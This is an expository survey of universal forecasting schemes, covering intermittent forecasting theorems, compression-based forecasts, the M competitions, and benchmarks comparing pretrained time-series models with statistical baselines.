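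The forecasts in this example are also well calibrated, since about half of the outcomes are 1s when the forecast is 1/2. So the loss can be steady and the calibration good when the learning period has barely begun. The record can show that learning is unfinished, for example when longer contexts start to improve the forecasts, but it cannot show that learning is finished. Dismissing such tables as far-fetched may well be right, but it relies on background knowledge.

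Even the long-run share of 1s can be impossible to estimate. Suppose a process has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and before each toss there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it switches coins. The long-run share of heads is 50%, but with probability 99.9% the first million tosses all come from one coin and show a share close to 90% or 10%. This has little effect on forecasts of the next toss, because they depend almost entirely on the current coin's bias. Predicting the next outcome can be feasible when learning the whole process is not, and vice versa.

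Takahashi (2011), in *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes*, gives estimators more freedom by letting them read as much of the series as they like before they state the probability of a given string to within a given error. For any list of such estimators, Takahashi constructs an ergodic process on which every one of them fails with probability 1, meaning that for some string and allowed error, the estimator either never answers or is wrong by more than that error. All computer programs can be put on one list, so there is a process on which every program fails.

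### Forecasting only at chosen times

Bailey's theorem rules out a forecaster who must be accurate every day from some point on. Morvai asked what happens if the forecaster may decline to forecast on most days, provided that the forecasts never stop altogether. His rule works as follows:

1. Take the whole record so far as the pattern, starting with the first outcome alone.
2. Wait until the pattern occurs again. The record up to the end of that recurrence becomes the new pattern.
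3. At that moment, forecast the next outcome. The probability of a 1 is the share of 1s among the outcomes that came right after the earlier recurrences.

In the series 10110100101101, the opening 1 recurs at the third outcome. The rule has no earlier cases, so it makes no forecast, and a 1 follows. The pattern is now 101, which recurs at the sixth outcome. The rule has one earlier case, a 1, so it forecasts a 1 with certainty, but a 0 follows. The pattern 101101 then recurs at the fourteenth outcome, and the rule forecasts the average of 1 and 0, or 1/2.

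For every stationary binary process, the difference between these forecasts and the true probabilities given the record tends to zero with probability 1. At each forecasting time, the record ends with a complete copy of the record at the previous forecasting time, so the forecaster looking back sees the same recent past, extended further each time. This turns the forward problem into the backward one, in which the past of a single outcome keeps growing. The true probabilities at these times and the average of the outcomes approach the same limit.

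Morvai also shows that, at the chosen times, guesses based on the rule do as well on average as those of someone who knows the true probabilities. The rule does not fail on processes like the one that defeats a forecaster who must guess every day, because it forecasts only in situations that have occurred before.

### The price of waiting

Suppose the outcomes in the example above are daily tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster must then wait 45 years on average for the string of 14 outcomes to recur before making a third forecast, which will be based on three cases. A string of 30 outcomes takes about a billion tosses, or 2.9 million years, to recur.

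Morvai proves a general version of this for processes with an entropy rate H above zero. Let c be any number between 1 and 2ᴴ. From some point on, if one forecast comes after λ outcomes, the next comes after more than c^λ outcomes.

His theorem states the result as a tower of powers, c^(c^(c^...)), whose height grows with the number of forecasts. The step-by-step version is more informative, because a tower with a base below about 1.44 stays bounded. For an entropy rate of 0.49 bits, c can be 1.4, and the tower never exceeds 1.89. But if we apply the step-by-step bound from a record of 14 outcomes, the next forecast comes after more than 110 outcomes and the following one after more than 10¹⁶.

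Morvai and Benjamin Weiss later called the scheme "not practical at all" in *Limitations on intermittent forecasting* (2005). In *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series* (2005), they made the same complaint about the rules of Bailey, Ornstein, Algoet and others for the backward problem, writing that these "consume data extremely rapidly". Györfi and colleagues considered even the simplest of those rules unrealistic in practice because it converges very slowly on coin tosses and simple Markov processes. Morvai and colleagues had already concluded in 1997 that it is "hopeless" to look for efficient estimates with a known rate unless prior information narrows down the possible processes.

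### Waiting for shorter patterns

The waits can be much shorter if the process meets a mild condition. Morvai and Weiss describe a rule that makes its k-th forecast after the last k outcomes recur, rather than waiting for the whole record to recur. On fair coin tosses, the rule makes its twentieth forecast after about two million outcomes on average.

The proof requires the probability of the next outcome to be almost surely continuous, which is weaker than the continuity condition for forecasting at every step. Sufficiently distant outcomes must again have almost no effect, but this can fail for a set of pasts with total probability zero. The odd-and-even process meets the weaker condition because its only exceptional past is an endless run of 0s.

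In *Intermittent estimation of stationary time series* (2004), Morvai and Weiss let the pattern length grow only like 3 log₂ k and extend the method to real numbers by rounding them more and more finely. On coin tosses, the hundredth forecast comes after an average of at most about 25 million outcomes, compared with about 10³⁰ if the pattern length is k. If the continuity condition fails, large errors can recur forever, but the forecasts' mean squared distance from the best possible forecasts still tends to zero.

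### Processes with a finite but unbounded memory

A process is finitarily Markovian if, for every past that can occur, some finite number of recent outcomes contains everything relevant to the next one. That number can differ from one past to another and has no upper limit. In the odd-and-even process, looking back to the latest 1 is enough. Renewal processes are also finitarily Markovian.

Morvai and Weiss (2007), in *On Estimating the Memory for Finitarily Markovian Processes*, test whether a context is long enough by extending it further back and checking whether the observed frequencies change. They use only extensions that have occurred often. With one permitted choice of settings, after a million outcomes, the test uses extensions that have occurred more than 1,000 times and tolerates frequency differences of up to 0.063. For any given context, the test gives the right answer from some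 point on.

This leads to accurate forecasts at any desired share of times below 100%, such as 99%. The forecaster selects contexts that have passed the test and together cover nearly all of the record, and makes no forecast when the current context is not one of them. It is an open question whether the share of times without a forecast can shrink to zero. Users also cannot confirm that the method suits their series, because Morvai and Weiss proved that no rule can distinguish finitarily Markovian processes from all other ergodic ones.

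*Limitations on intermittent forecasting* shows that a scheme cannot rely on pausing to avoid repeated errors on difficult processes if it must eventually forecast at every step on simple ones. If a scheme eventually stops pausing on every process of finite Markov order, then there is a stationary ergodic process on which, with probability at least 1/16, its forecasts are wrong by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

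The proof uses the same chain of numbered states as the proof of Bailey's theorem. The designer first gives every undecided state the label 1. The process then has a finite Markov order, so the scheme must eventually forecast at every step. There is therefore some high state where the probability that the scheme forecasts on the first visit is above 1/8. The designer chooses the next state's label to make that forecast as bad as possible and leaves all later labels at 1. The process still has a finite Markov order, so the designer can repeat this at higher and higher states forever.

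The result also implies Bailey's earlier theorem that no test can eventually determine whether a stationary ergodic process has a finite Markov order. If such a test existed, a forecaster could use frequency counts when the test indicated a finite order and Morvai's rule otherwise, and this would be a scheme of the kind the result rules out.

### Knowing when a forecast is reliable

For renewal processes, we can bound in advance how long it takes for the average log loss to come within a given distance of the optimum, because the smallest guaranteed redundancy over n observations is of the order of √n. Morvai and Weiss (2008), in *On Universal Estimates for Binary Renewal Processes*, study the harder problem of forecasting the expected time until the next event. If a machine last failed 40 days ago, the natural estimate is the average remaining time until failure on past occasions when 40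 days had passed without one.

The forecaster makes an estimate on day t only if the current number of days since the last event has occurred on at least about t^0.7 earlier days, or about 631 on day 10,000. If the gaps between events have a finite fourth moment, the share of days with a forecast tends to 100%, and the errors on those days tend to zero. A refinement that updates its estimates only when the length of the record doubles needs little more than a finite variance.

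Without any such condition, the simple average over all past occasions is still accurate on almost all days in the long run, but the forecaster can't tell from the record which days these are. No rule for choosing days can solve this problem for every renewal process if the share of chosen days must tend to 100%. A forecaster who accepts 99% can do without the condition by making no forecast during unusually long gaps.

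### Rates for processes whose memory fades

The learning period can again be bounded when the influence of the past fades at a known speed. Csiszár and Talata's *On Rate of Convergence of Statistical Estimation of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2010) approximates a process by Markov processes whose order grows with the length of the record. It assumes that every outcome has at least some minimum probability, whatever the past, and that the influence of outcomes more than k places back has a finite sum over all k. Under these conditions, it obtains a convergence rate with explicit constants that is close to the best possible for long records. Talata's *Divergence Rates of Markov Order Estimators* obtains a rate for a method that also estimates the order from the data.

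The rate measures the distance between the estimated process and the true one. If we generate a series from each process and match the two as closely as their probabilities allow, the distance is the share of places at which they still differ. Part of the error comes from ignoring the distant past and part from estimating probabilities with limited data. For instance, if outcomes more than ten places back can change the probability of the next outcome by at most 0.001, a forecaster loses little by learning only the 1,024 probabilities for contexts of length 10.

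Knowing that the conditions hold is not enough to bound the learning period. The process with the table of 2⁶⁰ entries satisfies both conditions, because no outcome ever has a probability below 10% and outcomes more than 61 places back have no effect. Yet no method can learn it from a million outcomes. The forecaster also needs a limit on how strongly outcomes at each distance can matter, and cannot get one from the record. Morvai and colleagues made a similar point about mixing conditions, which require distant parts of a series to be nearly independent. They prefer methods based on such conditions when the conditions are sure to hold, but add that there is essentially no way to test for them.

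## How do universal schemes compare with forecasting methods used in practice?

People who forecast sales, staffing or interest rates often have only a few hundred observations. They usually avoid a long learning period by assuming a simple form for the series and estimating a few numbers. These methods can fail badly when the assumption is wrong, but they are hard to improve on for short series.

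### What the standard methods assume

Simple exponential smoothing keeps an estimate of the current level of a series and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome. If the forecast was 100, the outcome is 110 and the smoothing rate is 0.3, the next forecast is 103. John Muth showed in 1960 that this is the best rule when the level drifts at random and each outcome is the level plus noise. Holt's method adds a trend, and the Holt–Winters method also adds a seasonal pattern.

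A forecaster using an ARIMA model replaces the series with the differences between successive outcomes, repeats this if necessary to remove a trend, and fits an ARMA model to the result. The method assumes that the differenced series is stationary and that a fixed linear rule forecasts it well.

With gradient-boosted trees, the forecaster describes each past date by a list of features, such as recent sales, the day of the week and the price, instead of starting from a formula for the series. A decision tree sorts the dates into groups by yes-or-no questions about the features and forecasts an average for each group. Each further tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The method assumes that the relation between features and outcomes will stay the same. It also cannot extend a trend by itself, because its forecasts stop changing once a feature moves beyond the range in the training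 data.

Forecasting methods used in practice guarantee little when their assumptions fail. On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., simple exponential smoothing with rate α eventually misses every outcome by 1/(2 − α), which is more than 1/2 for every positive α. Always forecasting 1/2 does better, and copying the outcome two places back gives no errors. An autoregressive model, which forecasts from a weighted sum of past outcomes, can handle this series. On any stationary ergodic series with a finite variance, its least-squares weights approach those of the best linear rule that uses the same number of past outcomes. But the best linear rule may be no better than always forecasting the mean, as on the series where each x is followed by 4x(1 − x).

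### Why strong assumptions help on a hundred points

Fitting m coefficients by least squares to n outcomes raises the expected squared error of the next forecast by roughly m/n of the noise variance. With 100 outcomes, that is about 3% for three coefficients and 30% for thirty. A three-coefficient rule that ignores some real structure therefore forecasts better than a thirty-coefficient rule that captures it, as long as ignoring the structure adds less than about 27% of the noise variance to the expected squared error.

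Universal schemes make far weaker assumptions than the forecasting methods used in practice, and their guarantees for short series are correspondingly weak. For squared error on outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound that Gaillard and Baudin prove for their regression tree allows a total regret of 494 after 100 outcomes, even against smooth rules that use only one past outcome. The total loss cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. A universal scheme may still do well on a short series, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

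### Economic series and call volumes

Biau and colleagues tested their mixtures on two American series: the monthly unemployment rate from 1948 to 2007, with 710 observations, and the daily federal funds interest rate from 2003 to 2007, with 1,200. They converted both to percentage changes to remove trends. The histogram, kernel and nearest-neighbor mixtures each had 50 experts, with five window lengths and ten resolutions. They compared the mixtures with 36 ARMA models, which used up to five past outcomes and five past shocks. The table gives the average squared error over nearly the whole series and over the last 50 forecasts. For ARMA, each column shows the lowest error among the 36 models, so the best model may differ between columns.

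| Method | Unemployment, all | Unemployment, last 50 | Interest rate, all | Interest rate, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram mixture | 15.66 | 4.82 | 9.78 | 0.52 |
| Kernel mixture | 15.44 | 4.99 | 9.77 | 0.57 |
| Nearest-neighbor mixture | 15.40 | 4.97 | 9.86 | 0.79 |
| Mixture of linear rules | 16.35 | 5.02 | 9.98 | 0.62 |
| Best ARMA model | 16.26 | 4.86 | 9.90 | 0.60 |

Over the whole series, the best universal mixture's error was 5% lower than the best ARMA model's for unemployment and 1% lower for the interest rate. This comparison favors ARMA, because nobody could have known in advance which of the 36 models would be the most accurate. The mixtures were also fast. On about 1,000 points, the nearest-neighbor method took between a tenth and a hundredth of the time needed for a single ARMA model.

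The universal mixtures compare less favorably with ARMA models over the last 50 forecasts. On unemployment, the best ARMA model in this period used no past outcomes or shocks, yet it beat the kernel and nearest-neighbor mixtures. When forecasting only the direction of change in unemployment, the three universal mixtures were right 68% to 70% of the time, compared with 78% for the best ARMA models.

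The errors on the interest rate are also much smaller at the end than on average, so a few turbulent periods largely determine the overall score. Both series passed standard tests for stationarity, but such tests can establish little. The theory doesn't explain the mixtures' success either, because if no error exceeds 1, the bound for 50 experts still allows an average excess of 0.33 after 710 outcomes.

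Biau and Patra used more data, with daily call volumes from 21 call centers and an average of 760 days per center. They made 1,911 forecasts with each method.

| Method | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor mixture for the median | 48.1 | 5,731 |
| Holt–Winters | 49.8 | 6,025 |
| Nearest-neighbor mixture for the mean | 52.4 | 6,536 |
| Average for the same day of the week | 54.1 | 7,183 |
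| Autoregressive model, 7 past days | 65.8 | 9,738 |
| Moving average | 179.0 | 62,448 |

The median mixture had the lowest error on both measures, but its absolute error was only about 3% lower than that of Holt–Winters. That difference is 1.7 calls, and each method's average error would have a standard error of about 1.3 calls if the forecast errors were independent. The universal scheme designed for squared error did worse than Holt–Winters on that measure. A simple average for the same day of the week came close to both, so most of the learnable structure was the weekly pattern, which Holt–Winters assumes from the start.

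For staffing, the upper end of the distribution may matter more than the middle. The mixture was much better at forecasting the number of calls exceeded on only 10% of days, with a loss of 12.27 against 19.31 for a linear model of the same quantile. At the lower end, the linear model was slightly better, with a loss of 13.22 against 13.71 for the mixture.

Ioannis Papageorgiou and Ioannis Kontoyiannis combine universal and standard methods in their work on Bayesian context trees. They reduce recent values to a few coarse symbols, average over all context trees as in context tree weighting, and give each context its own autoregressive model. On quarterly US unemployment and gross national product, with fewer than 300 observations each, they report lower squared errors than ARIMA, exponential smoothing and several neural networks. The method suits short series because it has few parameters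 when it uses only a few contexts, each with a simple linear rule.

### Forecasting with file compressors

In 2019, Chirikhin and Ryabko compared ordinary compression programs with official forecasts of two space-weather series. The monthly T-index describes the highest radio frequencies that the ionosphere can send back to Earth, and its record begins in 1938. The Kp-index rates geomagnetic storms from 0 to 9 every three hours. The table gives average absolute errors.

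| Series and horizon | zlib | ppmd | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-index, 1 month ahead | 11.3 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| T-index, average over 18 months | 20.8 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| Kp-index, 3 hours ahead | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Kp-index, average over 3 days | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The compressors were better than the official Kp forecasts one step ahead and slightly worse over the full horizon. The large gap at three hours may be due more to weak official forecasts than to the strength of the compressors. The official forecasts' error was roughly the same at every horizon, which suggests that they made little use of the latest reading.

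Chirikhin and Ryabko also used prior knowledge to prepare the T-index series for the compressors. They removed an 11-year cycle because they knew the typical length of the solar cycle. They also smoothed the series and took differences. In a later paper, they list trends among the method's limitations and recommend differencing or a similar transformation.

The same paper tests eight compressors on 3,257 monthly sunspot numbers, with about 50 rounds of forecasts from 2016 on. The compressor ppmd had an average absolute error of 7.2 one month ahead and 10.2 four months ahead, compared with 8.3 and 9.8 for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts. But a forecaster would not have known in advance to choose ppmd, and the mixture of all eight compressors had errors of 8.1 and 13.3, the same as zstd, another of the eight, had alone.

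The zstd program compressed the sunspot series to 8,400 bits, while ppmd compressed it to 8,528. This 128-bit difference gives zstd 2¹²⁸ times as much weight as ppmd, so the other seven programs have almost no effect on the mixture. This is consistent with the mixture bound, which limits total log loss over the whole record but does not ensure a low absolute error over the next four months.

Computing time is another obstacle. One four-month forecast with all eight compressors took nearly three hours. Using the first half of the data to choose a single compressor reduced this to about nine minutes.

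Other experiments with compression-based forecasts are encouraging but provide weaker evidence. *Experimental Investigation of Forecasting Methods Based on Universal Measures* (2011) reports that Boris Ryabko's mixture over all Markov orders made better short-range forecasts than software from the US National Geophysical Data Center. The experimenters also found settings that made the mixture consistently better than a second method at forecasting one step ahead, but settings found by searching can make a method look better than it would on new data. In Ryabko's own tests on the euro–dollar exchange rate, the mixture did better than the WinRAR compressor, but both are universal methods.

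### Text, music and proteins

Context methods were designed for discrete series. Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona (2011), in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models*, compared six of them on 18 text and computer files, 285 musical sequences (usually one instrument's part in a piece) and 19,676 proteins. Each method learned from the first half of a sequence and forecast the second half without further learning. The text files averaged 181,560 symbols, the musical sequences 12,726 and the proteins 187. The table gives the average log loss in bits per symbol. In the last column, the methods learned from other proteins with a similar structure instead of from the first half of the same protein.

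| Method | Text | Music | Proteins, own first half | Proteins, similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting for large alphabets | 3.02 | 1.21 | 4.56 | 1.94 |
| Prediction by partial match | 3.03 | 1.30 | 4.48 | 1.92 |
| Modified Lempel–Ziv | 3.20 | 1.56 | 4.88 | 2.25 |
| Binary context tree weighting | 3.34 | 1.49 | 4.86 | 2.64 |
| Probabilistic suffix tree | 3.52 | 1.59 | 8.09 | 2.88 |
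| Lempel–Ziv (LZ78) | 3.76 | 2.00 | 4.85 | 3.84 |

Prediction by partial match uses the longest context it has seen before and falls back on a shorter one if the next symbol has never followed that context. It performs about as well as the better version of context tree weighting. Plain Lempel–Ziv prediction performs worst on text and music, as its slow convergence would suggest. It skips many substrings when it cuts the series into phrases. The modified version recovers some of these by reading the series several times from different starting points.

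On text and music, every method needed far fewer than the 8 bits per symbol that equal probabilities would require. Large language models now predict English much better than these methods, but only after training on huge amounts of other text.

On single proteins, all six methods did worse than giving all 20 amino acids equal probabilities, which would lose 4.32 bits per symbol. Using the same amino-acid frequencies for every protein would lose 4.19.

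The sequences are too short for the number of possible symbols. If every protein had the same amino-acid frequencies, estimating them from 100 amino acids would add roughly 0.14 bits per symbol to the later loss. That would cancel the 0.13 bits gained by using these frequencies instead of equal probabilities, before the forecaster had learned anything about contexts. Begleiter and colleagues give a second reason. A protein usually consists of several parts with different functions and statistics, so statistics learned from its first half often don't help predict its second half.

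When the methods could learn from many similar proteins, all six beat the fixed frequencies, and the best loss fell to 1.92 bits. Part of this gain may come from near copies in the database, since the experimenters had removed only exact duplicates.

A change in the series can worsen predictions even on long records. On one binary file of about 22,000 symbols, prediction by partial match had a loss of 6.75 bits per symbol when it stopped learning halfway, compared with 3.76 in an earlier test where it kept learning throughout.

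The best forecaster was not the best at classifying proteins. When Begleiter and colleagues assigned proteins to structural groups, the modified Lempel–Ziv method had the lowest error rate, 14%, compared with 18% for the better version of context tree weighting.

### The M competitions

The best evidence on ordinary business and economic series comes from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The organizers hold back the last part of each series and score forecasts made without it. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the results of the first competition. It compared 21 methods, generally on 1,001 series, according to *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983). Simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones, and averages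 of several methods did better than most of the individual methods they combined.

The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series with between 20 and 144 observations each (*A novel weighted approach for time series forecasting based on visibility graph*, 2021). The most accurate method overall, the Theta method, is close to simple exponential smoothing with an added trend. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, later tested popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 of the monthly series and found them less accurate than eight statistical methods at every horizon. Chirikhin and Ryabko (2018), in *Experimental Study of the Accuracy of Compression-Based Forecasting Methods*, also used M3 series and judged their compressors' accuracy comparatively high. However, a series of at most 144 points contains very little repetition for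 a compressor to use.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 series. Their median length was 29 observations for yearly data, 88 for quarterly data and about 200 for monthly data. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series. The runner-up took a weighted average of nine statistical methods, using gradient-boosted trees trained on the whole collection to set the weights. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing.

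Entrants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast daily sales of 30,490 product-store combinations at Walmart, using up to about 1,900 days of data along with prices and calendar events. Gradient-boosted trees trained on many products at once dominated. The winning entry averaged such models with equal weights, and its error was 22% lower than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark. But only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

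Teams in the M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, forecast the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would rank in each fifth of the group by return. The benchmark assigned a probability of 20% to each fifth for every asset. Only about a quarter of the 163 teams did better, and the winner's loss was about 2% lower than the benchmark's. In such data, past prices may contain almost nothing useful for forecasting, and a universal scheme can at best learn this without much extra loss.

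### Why simple averages do well

One benchmark in M4 averaged the forecasts of three methods. Its mean percentage error was 12.6%, lower than the 12.7%, 13.1% and 13.8% of the three methods used alone.

The squared error of the average forecast equals exactly the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts around their own average. Suppose two methods forecast 8 and 12, and the outcome is 11. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The average forecast is 10, with a squared error of 1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of the two forecasts. The squared error of an equal average is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members, and the reduction is largest when their forecasts differ most.

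This guarantee involves no learning, but it is weaker than a regret bound because it refers to the average member rather than the best one. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a mixture that learns its weights has a total squared error at most about 1.15 above that of the best of ten forecasters. Gaillard and Baudin's bound for learning a smooth rule from scratch was 494 after 100 outcomes. Choosing among a few ready-made forecasters is much easier than learning the structure of the series.

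Even so, 1.15 is not negligible on a short series. Over 100 outcomes, it is 0.0115 per forecast. If the best method typically misses by 0.2, its squared error is 0.04, so the bound allows the mixture's loss to be up to 29% higher. This helps to explain the forecast combination puzzle, in which equal weights often do better than weights estimated from past errors. Estimated weights may be closer to the ideal in the long run, but on a short record, estimation errors can add more loss than better weights would remove.

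Cautious mixture predictors behave almost like equal averages at first. With the weights that Biau and colleagues use, an expert whose total squared error after 100 outcomes is 1 lower than another's has only about 11% more weight. Over a long series, differences between experts accumulate and the mixture moves away from equal weights.

Like universal schemes, the two best entries in the M4 forecasting competition learned from the data how to combine or adjust simple methods, but they learned from thousands of series at once. This reduces the amount of data needed from each series, although it assumes that the series have something in common.

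### Where universal schemes gain and lose

Universal schemes do best on long discrete series in which the same contexts recur. A text of 180,000 symbols contains many common words hundreds of times, and a piece of music repeats its themes. The forecaster does not need to know the language or the style, because it soon learns from the counts what tends to follow each context.

Most business series are too short and repeat too little for universal schemes to work well. Suppose a forecaster reduces 200 months of data to rises and falls and uses the last four as the context. Each of the 16 possible contexts then has only about 12 past cases on average, and the forecaster has discarded the size of every change. An exponential smoothing model uses all 200 values to estimate a few parameters.

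Trends cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a nearest-neighbor expert is given the series 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, finds the five past values closest to the last one, and averages the outcomes that followed them. It forecasts 98, and it can't forecast more than 100, because an average of past outcomes can't exceed the largest of them. Holt's method forecasts 101. A nearest-neighbor expert applied to the differences, which are all 1, also forecasts 101, but then the user has supplied the knowledge that the differences repeat. Biau and colleagues took differences in their experiments, as did Chirikhin and Ryabko.

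If the series drifts, more data may not help, because the old cases come from a process that no longer exists. Exponential smoothing handles slow drift in the level by giving old outcomes less weight, unlike a scheme that counts all past cases equally.

In experiments on numerical series, the universal schemes matched or slightly beat the standard methods on series of at least several hundred points whose trend had been removed or whose weekly cycle repeated about a hundred times. They tended to lose their advantage at longer horizons, where the most recent values are less informative.

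### Universal schemes as a safeguard

Defenders of universal schemes can accept all this and still argue that forecasters should keep one as a backup to their standard model. Forecasters would rely on the standard model while it is right, and the universal scheme would eventually detect any repeating pattern in the model's errors.

Under log loss, mixing a universal scheme with a standard model as a safeguard adds very little loss. Suppose the mixture gives the standard model a starting weight of 99% and the universal scheme 1%. By the mixture bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the standard model by at most about 0.0145 bits and that of the universal scheme by at most about 6.6 bits, however long the series is.

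Some practical evidence supports using universal schemes in combinations. Begleiter and colleagues describe Paul Volf's combination of context tree weighting and prediction by partial match. It did nearly as well as an advanced version of prediction by partial match on one standard collection of files, and better on another. But the weights must reflect the loss the forecaster cares about, as the sunspot experiment illustrates, because a combination weighted by compressed length can settle on a method that is not the best for the task.

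Mixing a standard model with a universal scheme improves on the standard model only if the universal scheme learns enough before the series ends or changes. Suppose the standard model loses 0.05 bits per outcome more than the best forecaster that uses the last five outcomes of a binary series. If the universal scheme is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule with contexts of length 5, the bounds guarantee that the mixture has a lower total loss than the standard model after about 2,850 outcomes. That is less than eight years of daily data or about 237 years of monthly data.

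## Does training on other series remove the learning period?

The two best entries in the M4 competition learned from thousands of series at once. Developers of pretrained forecasters go much further, training one large neural network on millions of series from many fields and then freezing its parameters. The network can then forecast a series outside its training data from that series' history, without any fitting. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai were among the early examples, and each has since had more accurate successors. If such a network forecasts well from a few dozen observations, training on other series seems to have removed the learning period.

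### Training supplies the starting weights

Every mixture predictor needs starting weights. The designer of a universal scheme chooses them to suit a whole family of processes, while pretraining estimates them from data.

Suppose each training series comes from a randomly chosen process, and training minimizes the network's expected log loss. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is a mixture of these processes, each starting with a weight equal to its frequency in the training data. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same forecasts as this mixture, and those forecasts would adapt to a new series even though the network's parameters never change.

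Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much such weights reduce the loss. They trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 256 tosses of a 20% or 80% coin, the transformer trained on only those two biases lost 2.293 bits less than the other. The corresponding exact mixtures differ by 2.290 bits. Compared with predicting from the coin's true bias, a mixture of the two coins loses at most 1 extra bit in total, while Laplace's rule, the mixture for evenly spread biases, loses about 3.3 extra bits on these coins.

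The saving depends on the new coin having one of the two biases. On a fair coin, the mixture of the two would lose about 0.32 bits per toss more than necessary, however long the series is, because it nearly always puts most of its weight on one of two wrong biases. The average excess loss of Laplace's rule would still go to zero.

### From a numerical history to a forecast

Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, describe a family of pretrained forecasters that the French company Mistral released in October 2026. Suppose a user wants to forecast the next day's electricity demand in 15-minute steps from the last 2,048 readings, which cover about three weeks. The largest model, with 209 million parameters, works as follows:

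1. It cuts the history into 64 patches of 32 readings. It rescales each patch by the mean and standard deviation of all the readings up to the end of that patch, and compresses extreme values.
2. A small network turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers.
3. A transformer updates these lists by combining information from different patches. Each patch can use only itself and earlier patches. Three placeholders stand for the three patches of the next day, and they can use the whole history.
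4. For each of the 96 future readings, the model outputs 21 quantiles, from the 1% level to the 99% level, and then reverses the rescaling.

This takes about a tenth of a second on eight processor threads. The model receives no dates and no seasonal period, so it has to pick up the daily cycle from the numbers alone.

The developers trained it with the quantile loss, which is lowest on average when the model outputs the quantiles of the mixture's forecast. In the main stage of training, they used only artificial series with various trends, seasonal patterns, kinds of noise and sudden shifts. They added real series in a shorter second stage. They therefore designed much of the prior themselves. Petralia and colleagues note that too much unpredictable variation in the training data makes forecasts too wide even for regular series, while too little makes the model overconfident.

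### Pretrained forecasters against statistical baselines

GIFT-Eval is the forecasting leaderboard with the most entries. It has 97 tasks, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast horizon. A method's score on a task is its error divided by that of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Its overall score is the geometric mean of its task scores. TIME is a newer benchmark with similar scoring. According to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), TIME's datasets were assembled to lie outside the public training collections.

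Chen and Wang (2026) collected the table's baseline scores in July 2026 and report them in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*. The scores for pretrained models are those that Petralia and colleagues list as of October 2026. N-BEATS is a neural network that users train separately on each dataset.

| Method | GIFT-Eval, quantile loss | GIFT-Eval, absolute error | TIME, quantile loss |
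|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.912 | – | – |
| N-BEATS | 0.816 | – | – |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.516 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 | 0.705 | 0.567 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.456 | 0.667 | 0.536 |
| Timestral-209M | 0.446 | 0.658 | 0.522 |

On GIFT-Eval, the best pretrained model in the table has about half the quantile loss of automatic ARIMA. Part of this advantage comes from better estimates of uncertainty rather than better central forecasts. On another benchmark, with 25 datasets, reported in *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), two methods fitted to each series separately had lower absolute errors (0.678 and 0.744) than the pretrained Chronos-Bolt (0.791), but Chronos-Bolt had the lowest quantile loss (0.624, against 0.716 and 0.860). Adler et al. (2026) also found, in *Beyond Accuracy*, that five pretrained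 forecasters were consistently better calibrated than two baselines.

Pretraining does not guarantee better forecasts. The *BOOM leaderboard* reports results on a benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems, where automatic ARIMA has an absolute error of 0.824. The pretrained model Toto does better, at 0.617, but VisionTS, also pretrained, does worse, at 0.991, which is barely better than the naive forecast.

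The order of the leading models is much less informative than their distance from the baselines. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, note that GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from only 28 datasets. They estimate that differences in absolute error between leading entries must be roughly 5% or more to be detected reliably. Timestral-209M and TimesFM-3 differ by 1.4%. Hyndman, in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, writes that a model with a narrow lead may be the wrong choice if it is slow or does badly on genuinely new data. In September 2026, all of GIFT-Eval's top ten entries were automated pipelines that choose among or combine several forecasters for each series.

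### Overlap between training and test data

A network can do well on a test simply because its training data contained the answers. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which Marcel Meyer and others examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

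GIFT-Eval provides a separate collection of series for training and records whether developers declare leakage of test data. In September 2026, developers had declared leakage for 17 of the 130 entries, none of them in the top ten. Chen and Wang caution that these declarations are not an independent audit. *Reverso* (2026) excludes one version of Chronos-2 from its comparison because that version was trained on datasets within GIFT-Eval. The Chronos-2 entry that Chen and Wang used is listed as having no leakage.

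A safer approach is to test on outcomes that did not exist during training. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 this way on 101 macroeconomic series, with observations from after the end of its documented training data, and found no statistically significant difference between it and the classical methods. The GIFT-Eval scores would suggest a much better result for TimesFM-3, although these 101 economic series are a narrow sample.

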